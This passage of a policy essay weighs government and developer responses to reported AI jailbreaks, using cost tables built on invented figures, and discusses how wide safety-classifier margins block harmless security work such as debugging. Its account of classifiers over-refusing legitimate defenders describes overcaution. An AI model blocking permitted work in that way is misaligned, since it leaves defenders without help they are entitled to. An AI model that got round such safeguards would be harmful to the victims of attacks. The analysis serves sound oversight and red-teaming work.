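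CNAS proposes that the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity before officials choose a response. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for testing. This information would give officials better evidence than they had on June 12, but it wouldn't establish how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension.

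### Turn severity into a response

Anthropic says it will begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. A complete response threshold would also specify what to do at lower severity levels and while the severity is still uncertain.

CNAS lists four responses that affect the model itself: patch the jailbreak, correct the safeguards more broadly, limit access to users with verified identities, or end public access. The best choice depends on how much harm each response prevents and how much it costs. The table leaves out the broader correction and uses invented figures for the other three.

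| Response | Cost per day | Share of harm prevented | Best if expected harm per day is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | None | None | Below $250,000 |
| Block the technique | $200,000 | 80% | $250,000 to $19 million |
| Verified customers only | $3 million | 95% | $19 million to $340 million |
| Withdraw the model | $20 million | 100% | Above $340 million |

The expected daily harm is the chance that the jailbreak is serious multiplied by the daily harm if it is. A 5% chance of $200 million a day gives $10 million a day, so the developer should block the technique and leave the model running. Withdrawing the model prevents only 5% more harm than limiting access to verified customers but costs another $17 million a day, so it makes sense only when that extra 5% exceeds $17 million a day.

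The answer changes if the developer isn't prepared. If it can't verify customers, withdrawal becomes the best choice at about $99 million a day in expected harm. If a new classifier also takes weeks to train, the developer can only withdraw the model or leave it exposed at first, and withdrawal makes sense above $20 million a day. Anthropic was close to that position on June 12, since it couldn't check nationality and hadn't yet trained the classifier. With these figures, a government that saw a little over a 10% chance of $200 million a day in harm could justify the suspension.

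Developers can use the same calculation to decide when to end a suspension. If tests on weaker models lower the estimated chance from 10% to 1%, expected harm falls to $2 million a day, and each further day offline costs ten times as much as the harm it prevents. A suspension order should therefore state which test results would justify lifting it. Developers can also make suspensions less likely by setting up identity checks and practising rapid classifier updates before anyone reports a jailbreak.

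### What the safety margin costs

The new classifier blocked the Amazon technique, but it also blocked some harmless programming work. Anthropic makes the same choice about how much harmless work to block whenever it sets its safety margin.

Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes writing exploits and testing a client's defences by breaking in. The safety margin consists mostly of "low-risk dual use", such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find, but it also includes some benign work, such as debugging and installing patches.

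The table compares a narrow and a wide margin, using invented figures for a million security requests of which 100 are harmful.

| Margin | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90 | 5,000 |
| Wide | 97 | 50,000 |

The wide margin stops seven more harmful requests and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or about 6,400 harmless requests for each harmful one. Fable sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so most users still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. If each blocked harmless request costs the user $2 in lost time, the wide margin is worth it when Fable's answer to the average harmful request it stops would lead to over about $13,000 more damage than Opus 4.8's answer. Help with an attack on a hospital could easily add that much damage, but help with defacing a small website probably wouldn't.

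Blocking defenders can also cause security failures. If one in every thousand of the extra blocks left a flaw unrepaired, and each flaw caused $10,000 of damage, the 45 flaws would cost $450,000. Adding the cost of lost time brings the total to about $77,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. A developer that counts only user frustration will set the margin too wide.

A wide margin and a missed attack affect different people. A wide margin most hinders people who test defences for a living and don't have access to Mythos. Even reading about the subject can set off the classifiers. Fable switched to Opus 4.8 while Resilient Cyber's author was using it to look for research on jailbreaks. The victims of a missed attack may never have used Claude, and they will rarely learn that an AI model was involved.

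Customers complain about blocked requests and can leave, which gives a company a reason to make the margin too narrow. The suspension gave Anthropic a reason to widen it, because one reported jailbreak cost the company 19 days of sales of its best public model. The government loses nothing when Fable refuses to debug a program, and officials who judge a developer only by the jailbreaks that get through will encourage it to block too much.

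A public measure of both kinds of error could help. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The index includes a test of common jailbreaking techniques, but that test doesn't measure how long a persistent attacker would need to find a jailbreak.

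A developer can measure that itself by having similar red teams attack the same model at several margins. If a wider margin raises the average search from 30 hours to 35 but blocks ten times as many harmless requests, it will deter too few extra attackers to justify the added blocks. If it raises the average to 300 hours, it may be worth the complaints. The developer could also give verified security staff a narrower margin than anonymous users, since blocking their requests is more likely to interrupt legitimate work and less likely to stop an attack.
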